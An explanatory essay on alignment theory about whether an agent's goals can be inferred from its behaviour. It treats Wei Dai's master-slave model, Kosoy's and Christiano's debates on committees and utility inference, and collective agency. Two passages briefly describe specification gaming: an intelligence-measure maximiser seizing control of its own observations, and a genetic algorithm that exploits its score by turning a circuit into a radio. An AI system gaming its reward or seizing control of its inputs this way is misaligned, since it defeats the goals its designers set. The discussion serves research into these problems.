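In 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a toy model of the mind as a test for any procedure for extracting preferences. The model has two parts, which he called the master and the slave. The master stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power, but it cannot act. The slave stands for the conscious mind and chooses everything the agent does and says. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has made it want.

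The master controls the slave by giving it pleasure or pain and by rewriting its goals. It might give the slave a passion for number theory to gain status. Years later, if politics offers more status, the slave may suddenly feel that mathematics is a waste of time. The slave doesn't know why its interests change, because it is unaware of the master.

A procedure applied to one year of this agent's behaviour would probably infer that it loves number theory. Applied to forty years, the procedure might infer that the agent wants status, because that one simple goal would explain several unrelated careers. Asking the agent wouldn't help, since the slave would honestly reply that it loves mathematics for its own sake.

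Wei Dai considered three sets of goals we could extract: the master's, the slave's, or a compromise between them. If we treat the agent as a whole, the slave looks like a subroutine, and we don't normally count a subroutine's task among a mind's real preferences. But the slave is the conscious part, and it could act on its current goals before the master changed them. Its goals are unstable, though, so the answer would depend on when we extracted them. Wei Dai wasn't sure how to justify a compromise.

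We can't use predictive success to choose between these answers either. The slave's goals probably predict the agent's actions better over the next week, and the master's goals over the next few decades. Anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf has to make another normative assumption about whose goals matter.

### A committee with an efficient compromise

Christiano asked Kosoy what her approach would return for a committee of several people. He thought the right answer would be the result of some bargaining process among the members, and he didn't see how her approach would find it by looking for the preferences that the committee satisfies most effectively.

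Kosoy replied with an argument about cooperative, perfectly rational members. Suppose that their joint policy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available policy would be better for one member without being worse for another. Suppose also that they can choose between policies by lot. Then there are weights c₁ to cₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the joint policy maximises

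c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions. A single utility function therefore explains the committee's behaviour.

The proof is easy to picture for two members. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one member's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Choosing between two policies at random, with the right odds, gives any point on the line segment between them, so the points form a convex shape. An efficient policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

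Suppose Carol and Dan must choose between outcomes X, Y and Z. The last three columns show the weighted sum for three weights on Carol, with the remaining weight on Dan.

| Outcome | Value to Carol | Value to Dan | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If Carol's weight is w, then X is worth w, Y is worth 1 − w, and Z is worth 0.6 whatever w is. The committee's choice of Z therefore fits any w from 0.4 to 0.6, so we can infer that neither member dominates, but not whether they have equal weight.

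Further choices can narrow the range. Suppose the committee later chooses between Z and an outcome worth 0.9 to Carol and 0.2 to Dan. If it keeps Z, Carol's weight is at most 0.57, and if it switches, her weight is at least 0.57. Kosoy expected the range of possible utility functions to become narrow in a sufficiently complex game, and suggested choosing something like the middle of the remaining range.

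The weights mean little unless both members' values are on a common scale. Doubling all of Carol's numbers leaves her preferences unchanged, but the choice of Z would then fit weights from 0.25 to 0.43. We also can't infer from the choice that the committee has two members, because one person who valued the outcomes at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would also choose Z.

Kosoy also acknowledged that a compromise inferred from a small set of options may differ from the bargain that the members would strike over a larger set. Suppose a new outcome is worth 0.95 to Carol and 0.3 to Dan. With equal weights it scores 0.625, so an agent maximising the inferred utility function would always choose it over Z. Nash bargaining, a standard theory, assumes instead that the parties maximise the product of their gains. If Carol and Dan each get 0 without an agreement, they would draw lots and pick the new outcome only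 one time in seven. Kosoy wasn't sure whether this was a serious flaw.

### Committees that have not found one

Christiano objected that Kosoy's argument assumes away the main difficulty. Rational agents may eventually reach an efficient compromise, but almost no real committee has.

For example, Carol and Dan might take turns, choosing X one day and Y the next. Each then gets 0.5 a day on average, although both would get 0.6 if they always chose Z. No weights can explain this behaviour, because every weighted sum gives Z 0.6 and taking turns 0.5. An observer who applied the noisy-choice model to the committee's record would conclude that it values X and Y equally and Z least, even though both members would accept Z instead of taking turns.

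Majority voting can produce behaviour that fits no ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one member of a committee ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The committee's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member's preferences are consistent.

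Christiano preferred to predict how the members would deliberate, including how they would work out a compromise, and to use whatever they concluded. He didn't see how Kosoy could recover the compromise from inefficient decisions without also predicting their deliberation. Kosoy thought a good enough inference method would implicitly recover the results of long deliberation.

Deliberation would probably help Carol and Dan, since both gain by switching to Z. It may not help Condorcet's committee. If the members vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Their conclusion would therefore depend on the order of discussion, which an observer simulating the deliberation would have to choose.

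### People whose preferences shift

Christiano thought individual people raise the same difficulty. A person might consist of interacting processes with different preferences. The person's preferences might also change over time, depend on the options available, or conflict with their preferences about what to prefer. He expected real people to be messier than any of these simple models.

When preferences change over time, even a person's incentives may not determine what they do. Suppose that someone values chocolates at their number divided by (1 + 2 × the delay in days). Each day she can have one chocolate immediately or two the next day. If she considers only today's choice, she takes the one, because it is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 0.67. If she expects today's choice to set the pattern for the next five days too, she waits, because taking one each day is worth a total of 1.88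 and waiting each day is worth 1.91.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes such a person as a population of successive selves who bargain with one another. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he argues that people's predictions of their own behaviour can create self-enforcing contracts between these selves, so no one can predict unique preferences from prior incentives. An observer who saw the woman wait would infer more patience than one who saw her eat the chocolate, although she discounts the future the same way in both cases.

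Preferences also often depend on which options are available. A shopper may choose A over B, but switch to B when the shop adds a decoy, a slightly worse version of B. This violates a consistency condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Economists sometimes explain such choices with several selves whose preferences combine differently in different situations. But Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that these models typically have no testable implications unless the observer limits the number of selves, even if the observer knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine.

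The number of selves therefore matters in the same way as the length of a goal's description. In an earlier working paper, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) measured how far a person's choices depart from rationality by counting "mistakes". They found that, under an extra assumption about scale, a model generally needs at most five utility functions per mistake. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) makes a similar point about an older model, which can explain any pattern of choices if it uses enough different rankings, but gives a more appealing explanation when it needs fewer.

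Ant colonies have far more members than a practical model of a shopper would, yet their choices can be more consistent than a shopper's. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies divided about equally between two kinds of nest, and adding an inferior decoy did not affect their choices. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt concluded that a colony can suppress its members' systematic errors as well as their random ones.

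A likely reason is that the ants don't all compare the nests. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* explains that the colony's preference emerges from interactions among ants that may each know only one of the options, and is not a simple sum of individual comparisons. Kosoy's weighted sum is a poor model of a colony because the ants don't have consistent utility functions to add up. However, *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that these colonies are consistent only in some situations, and that a slime mould's preferences between foods change when more options are available.

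A conflict between a preference and the wish not to have it is harder to treat as a vote. A smoker may want cigarettes but wish that he didn't. An observer could estimate the weight of each preference from the number of cigarettes he smokes, but the smoker might reply that the craving shouldn't count at all. After long reflection he might give up smoking or decide to stop feeling guilty about it. Christiano expected the course of such conflicts to depend on the path the reflection takes, in which case there may be no single answer to find.

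### Larger agents built from smaller ones

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour, including how it responds to interventions.

Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part has reward as its own goal, but the researchers prove that, for a single decision, the pair behaves like one agent that maximises reward. They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose policies never respond to anything can't form an agent with a non-trivial goal.

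They then simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. The table compares the average error of these predictions with the average error from assuming that pollution wouldn't change.

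| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error with no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: maximise total reported value and charge voters for the costs they impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median: adopt the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: let one randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first rule turns each country into something like Kosoy's efficient committee, so its success is unsurprising. Under the last rule, much of the error comes from the random draw, which neither forecast could predict. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. Their definition requires a country's utility function to depend only on its own citizens. Without that requirement, the test would be uninformative, because suitable utility functions could reproduce any set of pollution levels.

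Other researchers attribute beliefs to groups. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats a simulated school of fish as having a belief about which way the water gets darker, and hypothesises that the movements of the whole school carry out the inference. Such descriptions may hold only for special groups. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) proves that a collection of specifically designed agents is equivalent to a larger system that draws inferences, but the equivalence is "very fragile" and fails after simple changes to the agents or their interactions.

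Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. An outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability. A larger agent has a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Kosoy's argument, which gives it the distribution

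P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

where the weights β add up to 1. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

Suppose Carol's probabilities for X, Y and Z are 18, 1 and 81 per cent, and Dan's are 1, 18 and 81 per cent. An agent that combines their utilities with equal weights gives Z about 91 per cent and the others about 5 per cent each. Carol's and Dan's expected utilities both rise from −0.53 to −0.49. Averaging their probabilities instead would lower both to −0.77. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging, which amounts to choosing a dictator at random, can never benefit some members without harming others. Weighted sums of utilities can benefit everyone, but only with at least three possible outcomes.

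These gains depend on an odd feature of the definition, which uses one distribution for both what Carol does and what she wants. Any randomness in her behaviour therefore counts as a loss to her. She would do better still if Z always happened, even though on her own she brings it about only 81 per cent of the time.

Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent can be split into any number of different subagents. They raise one subagent's utility for an outcome and lower another's so that the weighted sum stays the same. Carol and Dan's combined distribution therefore fits countless other pairs, and larger groups as well. The split also matters to anyone who wants to benefit the parts, because an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

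## Is this a more general problem than designing a goal-directed machine?

Kosoy proposed a score I(A, U) for how well a system A serves a utility function U, which could be used both to design machines and to infer goals. A designer chooses U and looks for one A with a high score. Someone inferring a goal starts with A, which may be an ant colony or a committee that nobody designed, and looks for the U that fits it. The claim that inference is more general rests on its need for a score that works for every system, including those that nobody would build.

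### One score, two searches

The table shows three tokens in the five-cell corridor. Each starts in cell 2 and pushes six times. The entries give the number of pushes that leave the token where the goal requires, followed by the percentage of the 64 possible push sequences that do worse.

| System | Be in cell 5 | Be in cell 3 | Be in cell 1 | Be in any cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes right | 4 (98%) | 1 (20%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
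| Always pushes left | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (98%) | 6 (0%) |
| Alternates, right first | 0 (0%) | 3 (88%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (0%) |

A designer starts with a goal and compares the systems in that goal's column. If the goal is to get a token into cell 5, the best of these systems is the one that always pushes right. An observer has one system and must infer its goal from the entries in its row. The totals don't help with this, because "be in any cell" has the highest total in every row or ties for it. Every token achieves that goal, so achieving it is no evidence that a system has it.

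The percentages solve this problem. Kosoy suggested early on that we attribute to a system the utility function for which it is most likely to outscore a random system. She later developed this idea into the agency score. Under the early rule, the three tokens have the goals of being in cells 5, 1 and 3 respectively.

A designer could use the percentages too, because they never reverse the order of two systems in a column. But an observer can't always use a designer's score, because an observer has to compare goals as well as systems that serve the same goal. If someone multiplied all the totals for cell 3 by 100, the designer's choices would stay the same, but the token that always pushes right would have its highest total for cell 3.

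A correct score would therefore let us specify design as a search through the possible programs for the one that scores highest for the chosen goal. But one working design, such as a good thermostat, gives us no information about the goals of a different system, such as a bacterium.

However, this argument concerns the score as well as the answer that inference gives. A designer needs to know more than each system's goal, because a weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one. The argument also doesn't imply that anyone must solve the general problem first, since engineers built thermostats and chess programs without a theory of bacteria's goals.

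### Early arguments about going backwards

Wei Dai's post *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* started a discussion on the forum LessWrong that continued into 2010. One reader, Mitchell Porter, objected that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, and that decision theory can't supply them because it assumes them. Wei Dai replied that we know in principle how to turn a utility function into a physical object, by writing an AI that pursues it and then describing the AI and its hardware down to the quantum level. He argued that we could also, in principle, go backwards by checking whether an object matches any possible implementation of any possible utility function.

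Vladimir Nesov, another participant, answered that a design with a slot for a utility function covers only a small fraction of all programs, so an arbitrary program will match none of its versions. If programs are 1,000 bits long and the design reserves 100 of those bits for the utility function, it covers 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, and a human brain is very unlikely to be among them. Nesov thought the work had to start from arbitrary programs and required understanding them well enough to see preferences in them.

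Wei Dai explained that he had meant to include flawed implementations. But he recognised that two different utility functions might then correspond to the same object, so the method would also need a theory of which implementation is more flawed. This is the problem of the planner again, and another participant pointed out that what is a bias in one agent can be a heuristic in another.

Kosoy was more optimistic in a later discussion. She proposed a mathematical operator that would take a description of any agent, such as a scanned brain or a record of its conversations, and return a utility function. The operator would not be specific to humans, so it would apply equally to an animal, an alien or another AI. A critic replied that such an operator is trivial, because a utility function could be tailored to someone's behaviour. It might, for example, give them a strong preference for putting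 the left foot forward when they see a deodorant advertisement on certain Tuesdays.

Kosoy answered that her utility functions apply to whole universes, not to individual choices, and that there is no trivial way to find one that a given agent serves with nearly maximal intelligence. This doesn't fully meet the objection, since a function over universes can also assign high utility to universes in which the agent makes exactly the choices it does. She allowed that the operator might need to give more weight to simple utility functions. A reply to the forum question *How do you construe a utility function* similarly held that it is easy to get some utility function from observations, and that the key problem is compressing the result. But Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that compression alone doesn't separate a system's goals from its mistakes.

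The critic also argued that people have no utility function to find, since their preferences can form cycles and depend on how someone presents the options. Kosoy compared people to a chess program that searches ten moves ahead when it has time and otherwise follows quick rules such as "check when you can". The program doesn't always choose the best move, but its goal is still to win. The comparison shows that inconsistent choices are compatible with a single goal, but not that people have one, because we already know what the programmer intended.

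### Goals about the physical world

Kosoy later planned to first define what it means for a physicalist agent to have a given set of values, and then use this definition to specify a procedure that infers such an agent's values from its source code, a record of observations, or both. She held that talking about utility functions that apply to physical reality is meaningless without a theory of physicalist agents.

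The design literature supports her on this point. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted a score for how well an agent would achieve goals if someone ran it in the real world. They thought Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence was the right type of formalisation. But it rewards agents for what they observe, so the highest scorers would probably be those that find clever ways to seize control of their own observations. A better score would have to evaluate what happens in the environment. It would also need a way to identify the things the goal is about in any model of the world, which is the problem that led Kosoy and Appel to define goals over computations.

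Designers can't avoid this difficulty by choosing the goal themselves. *Embedded Agency* separates the engineering problem of building a learning agent with a real-world goal from the problem of working out what building one means. The same part of the theory is therefore missing whether we want to design a goal-directed machine or infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

### The alien species

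Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that Kosoy's plan would work. She thought it would require a model of human imperfections as well as of rational behaviour, and that building one would be more like psychology than decision theory.

Kosoy replied with a thought experiment. Suppose we discover intelligent aliens, the Zerg, whose values and biases differ from ours. They cooperate fully while thousands of brilliant people study them for many generations. Kosoy thought these researchers would probably come to understand what the Zerg value. They could then do the same with a second and a third species, and the work would come to resemble discovering physical laws. She believed that mathematics can specify how to discover physical laws, as Solomonoff's theory of prediction attempts to do, so she concluded that it can probably also specify how to discover an unknown agent's values.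 She found it implausible that only a Zerg could ever understand Zerg values. That would also suggest that no person can understand another.

Christiano found the comparison with Solomonoff strange because he was already assuming that the observer could make powerful inferences, and wanted to know what problem the observer should apply them to. Physicists can reject a theory when it predicts the wrong result, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no behaviour could rule out an account of what the Zerg want. The researchers might agree on one account only because they share human assumptions. Kosoy's argument makes it plausible that some procedure exists, since the researchers would be following one, but it doesn't show that the procedure is simple or free of human assumptions.

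Wei Dai asked what would happen if the Zerg's values depended on philosophical questions they hadn't settled. Kosoy answered with an example in which the Zerg consider "rubes" sacred and "bleggs" abhorrent. They agree that red cubes are rubes and blue eggs are bleggs, but they disagree about blue cubes. Kosoy would treat this disagreement as uncertainty about a fact that reasoning could settle, so if the Zerg would eventually conclude that blue cubes are rubes, she would count blue cubes as valuable to them now. This works only if all the Zerg would reach the same conclusion whatever order they considered the arguments in.

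### Separating goals from beliefs

Kosoy used another example to explain how one procedure could handle irrational agents. She attributed irrationality to limited computing power and odd starting beliefs about questions that more reasoning could settle.

A patient can take a conventional pill or a homeopathic one, and wants whichever works. She starts out 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works better, but she also knows that a controlled trial favoured conventional medicine. If she has to choose immediately, she has no time to work out whether the trial bears on the question, so she ignores it and takes the homeopathic pill. If she has time to think, she realises that the trial's result shows which pill works, and takes the conventional one.

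Suppose the patient has time to think on only one occasion in ten. She will take nine homeopathic pills for every conventional one, so an observer who uses the noisy-choice model and ignores her beliefs would infer a strong preference for homeopathic pills. Kosoy's method looks for a utility function that makes her choices best in both situations, given what she believes in each. A preference for homeopathic pills explains only the choices she makes in a hurry, while the goal of taking whichever pill works also explains why she switches when she has time to think.

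In this model, choices made after long thought are the main evidence of what the patient wants. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The patient might want the pill that doesn't work, but this fits her behaviour only if thinking about the trial leads her to the wrong conclusion. Kosoy rules this out by assuming that deliberation reveals the truth. The assumption is reasonable for a patient reading about a trial, but less so for someone who uses extra time to invent excuses.

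Kosoy acknowledged that inferring goals and beliefs together could lead to overfitting, since an odd enough set of beliefs can explain almost anything. She hoped that the right formalism would strike a balance, but had no conclusive argument that it would.

### No feedback

Taylor's main objection was that a procedure for extracting values gets no feedback, so nobody could tell whether it was wrong. She thought its inventors would more or less have to solve cognitive science, decision theory and the choice of a prior at the first attempt. Short-term predictions of what people will do don't have this problem, because anyone can compare them with what happens.

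Kosoy answered that if we can specify what would count as success in the psychological research, we can include those criteria in the definition of the goal and leave the research to the machine. She also suggested using a very capable mathematical system to calculate how an inferred utility function ranks precisely described scenarios, so that people could look for absurd results. She admitted that this would work only for fairly simple scenarios, leaving plenty of room for errors in complicated ones.

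The objection is right that designing for a goal differs in an important way from inferring one, because the designer already knows the goal. Someone who designs a thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees can check it with a thermometer. An observer has no such check on a person's goal, but can test a method on artificial agents whose goals someone chose and then hid. Success with these agents doesn't guarantee success with people, whose mistakes may be of a different kind.

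Taylor saw more promise in a cautious method that guarantees some benefit across a class of priors and models of human irrationality, rather than committing to one of each. She thought Kosoy's research on defining physicalist agents might help, though she wasn't too optimistic.

### Whether the best-fitting goal is the right one

Christiano agreed that there are utility functions we would be happy to see maximised, and that observing people is the way to find one. But he doubted that choosing the U with the highest I(A, U) would give a satisfactory answer. He gave the inefficient committee as one reason, since the goal that best fits its behaviour isn't the compromise its members would want. He also didn't think a utility function represented his own behaviour well. Asking him questions could reveal many of his likes and dislikes, but he thought the answers wouldn't define a utility function.

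Kosoy replied that a utility function should be judged by whether it is a good standard for a person's decisions, not by how well it describes them. Calling a behaviour a bias implies that some other behaviour would have been better. People who notice a bias in themselves usually conclude that they made a stupid choice, not that they don't know what they want. She asked what would make any choice right or wrong if people had no real values that they were imperfectly pursuing.

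This is a good argument that some standard exists, but not that the standard is a single fixed utility function. Christiano thought choices could still be better or worse for someone whose preferences conflict or change.

His alternative, as with the committee, was to predict what a person would conclude after long deliberation. This requires no theory of how the person's mind is organised. The person could even rate possible actions directly, on a scale from 0 to 1, so nobody would have to define what a goal about the physical world is.

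Kosoy objected that this approach still needs a formal description of the person, which would have to come from neuroscience or observation. She also thought the simulated deliberation would take so much computation that no machine could make good use of its result. After the exchange, she believed for a time that a theory of physicalist agents might be unnecessary. She then decided that it was needed, because a machine can only pursue utility functions that are tractable enough to learn about, and she expected her own method to produce such functions.

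If Christiano is right, we could find out what people want without having a score for every system. But his method applies only to systems that deliberate, which excludes thermostats and bacteria, so it solves a narrower problem and does not solve the general one.

### Whether one method can suit every system

The claim of generality assumes that a single correct score exists. Wei Dai asked how we would recognise it if our preferences determine which extraction method is correct and we can't know those preferences precisely until we extract them. Nesov accepted that we have to make a good enough guess at the method, because he thought no universal method interprets every agent as that agent would prefer.

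For any method of inferring goals, a programmer could write a program that contains a copy of the method and protests at whatever goal the method assigns to it. Whether the protest expresses a real preference is itself a matter of interpretation, so the agent's own view can't settle the choice of method. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on an agent's behalf. It matters less to someone who wants a short and accurate description of what the agent does, because the agent doesn't have to approve of the description.

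Kosoy thought her operator would give a stable answer for intelligent agents but probably an unstable one for unintelligent systems. A critic accepted that one can work out the goal of a system that really does maximise a utility function, such as an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips, but saw assigning a utility function to an agent that doesn't have one as a very different problem. A score may therefore be defined for every system but give a meaningful goal only for some.

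Designers have an advantage over observers because they can choose a system that suits their theory. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* explains that a utility function is a good model for the AI that designers are trying to build, because they want it to be predictable and to have stable preferences. It is a bad model for beings that lack these properties, and there are infinitely many other ways to model a person's preferences.

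People may still be an easier case than systems in general. In the discussion that Wei Dai started, one participant thought that some people's beliefs and desires are separate enough that there is a fairly clear way to help them, even if no rule separates the two in every possible mind. He compared the problem to medicine. Medieval monks had herbal remedies that worked to some extent without any unified theory, and modern medicine still combines many techniques, from surgery to biochemistry. But he allowed that it might instead be like designing a wing, where one set of laws underlies everything.

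Kosoy preferred to start with the general concept because she considered human-specific concepts hopelessly complex. If she was right, a general definition might be easier to write down than one specific to people, but its inputs would still be complex.

### From a definition to a usable algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein defended the search for definitions with an analogy to chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which builds a tree of every possible continuation and works backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but practical chess programs can be understood as approximations of this solution. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for intelligent agents in general.

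A correct I(A, U) would be such a foundation, but it would be even further from a working program. About 10³⁰¹ programs are 1,000 bits long, so nobody could score them all. Even a feasible search might exploit any flaw in the score. Soares and Fallenstein describe a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, that was set the task of making an oscillator. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A search for a utility function could similarly find one that merely restates the system's behaviour.

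Kosoy suggested training a learning algorithm to infer goals. The trainer would create many artificial agents with known utility functions, show the algorithm how they behave, and check whether it recovers their goals. The trainer would then apply the algorithm to people. Christiano replied that the artificial agents would have to be as sophisticated as people, and that anyone who could simulate such human-like agents would already have a powerful AI.

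Kosoy thought the artificial people needed to be only as complex as the algorithm's own model of a person. Christiano disagreed, because the algorithm can tell that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve them in a human-like way, so an artificial person who couldn't solve them would be an obvious fake. Kosoy proposed that the simulated world generate each puzzle together with its answer and secretly give the artificial person the answer. Christiano pointed out that not every problem can be generated this way, since puzzles built around a known answer may look different from those that arise naturally.

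He also doubted that a complete description of a utility function would be enough to act on. Suppose someone strongly objects to any text that contains a hidden message. If the message is encrypted well enough, a machine with an exact description of this person's preferences still can't identify which texts to avoid.
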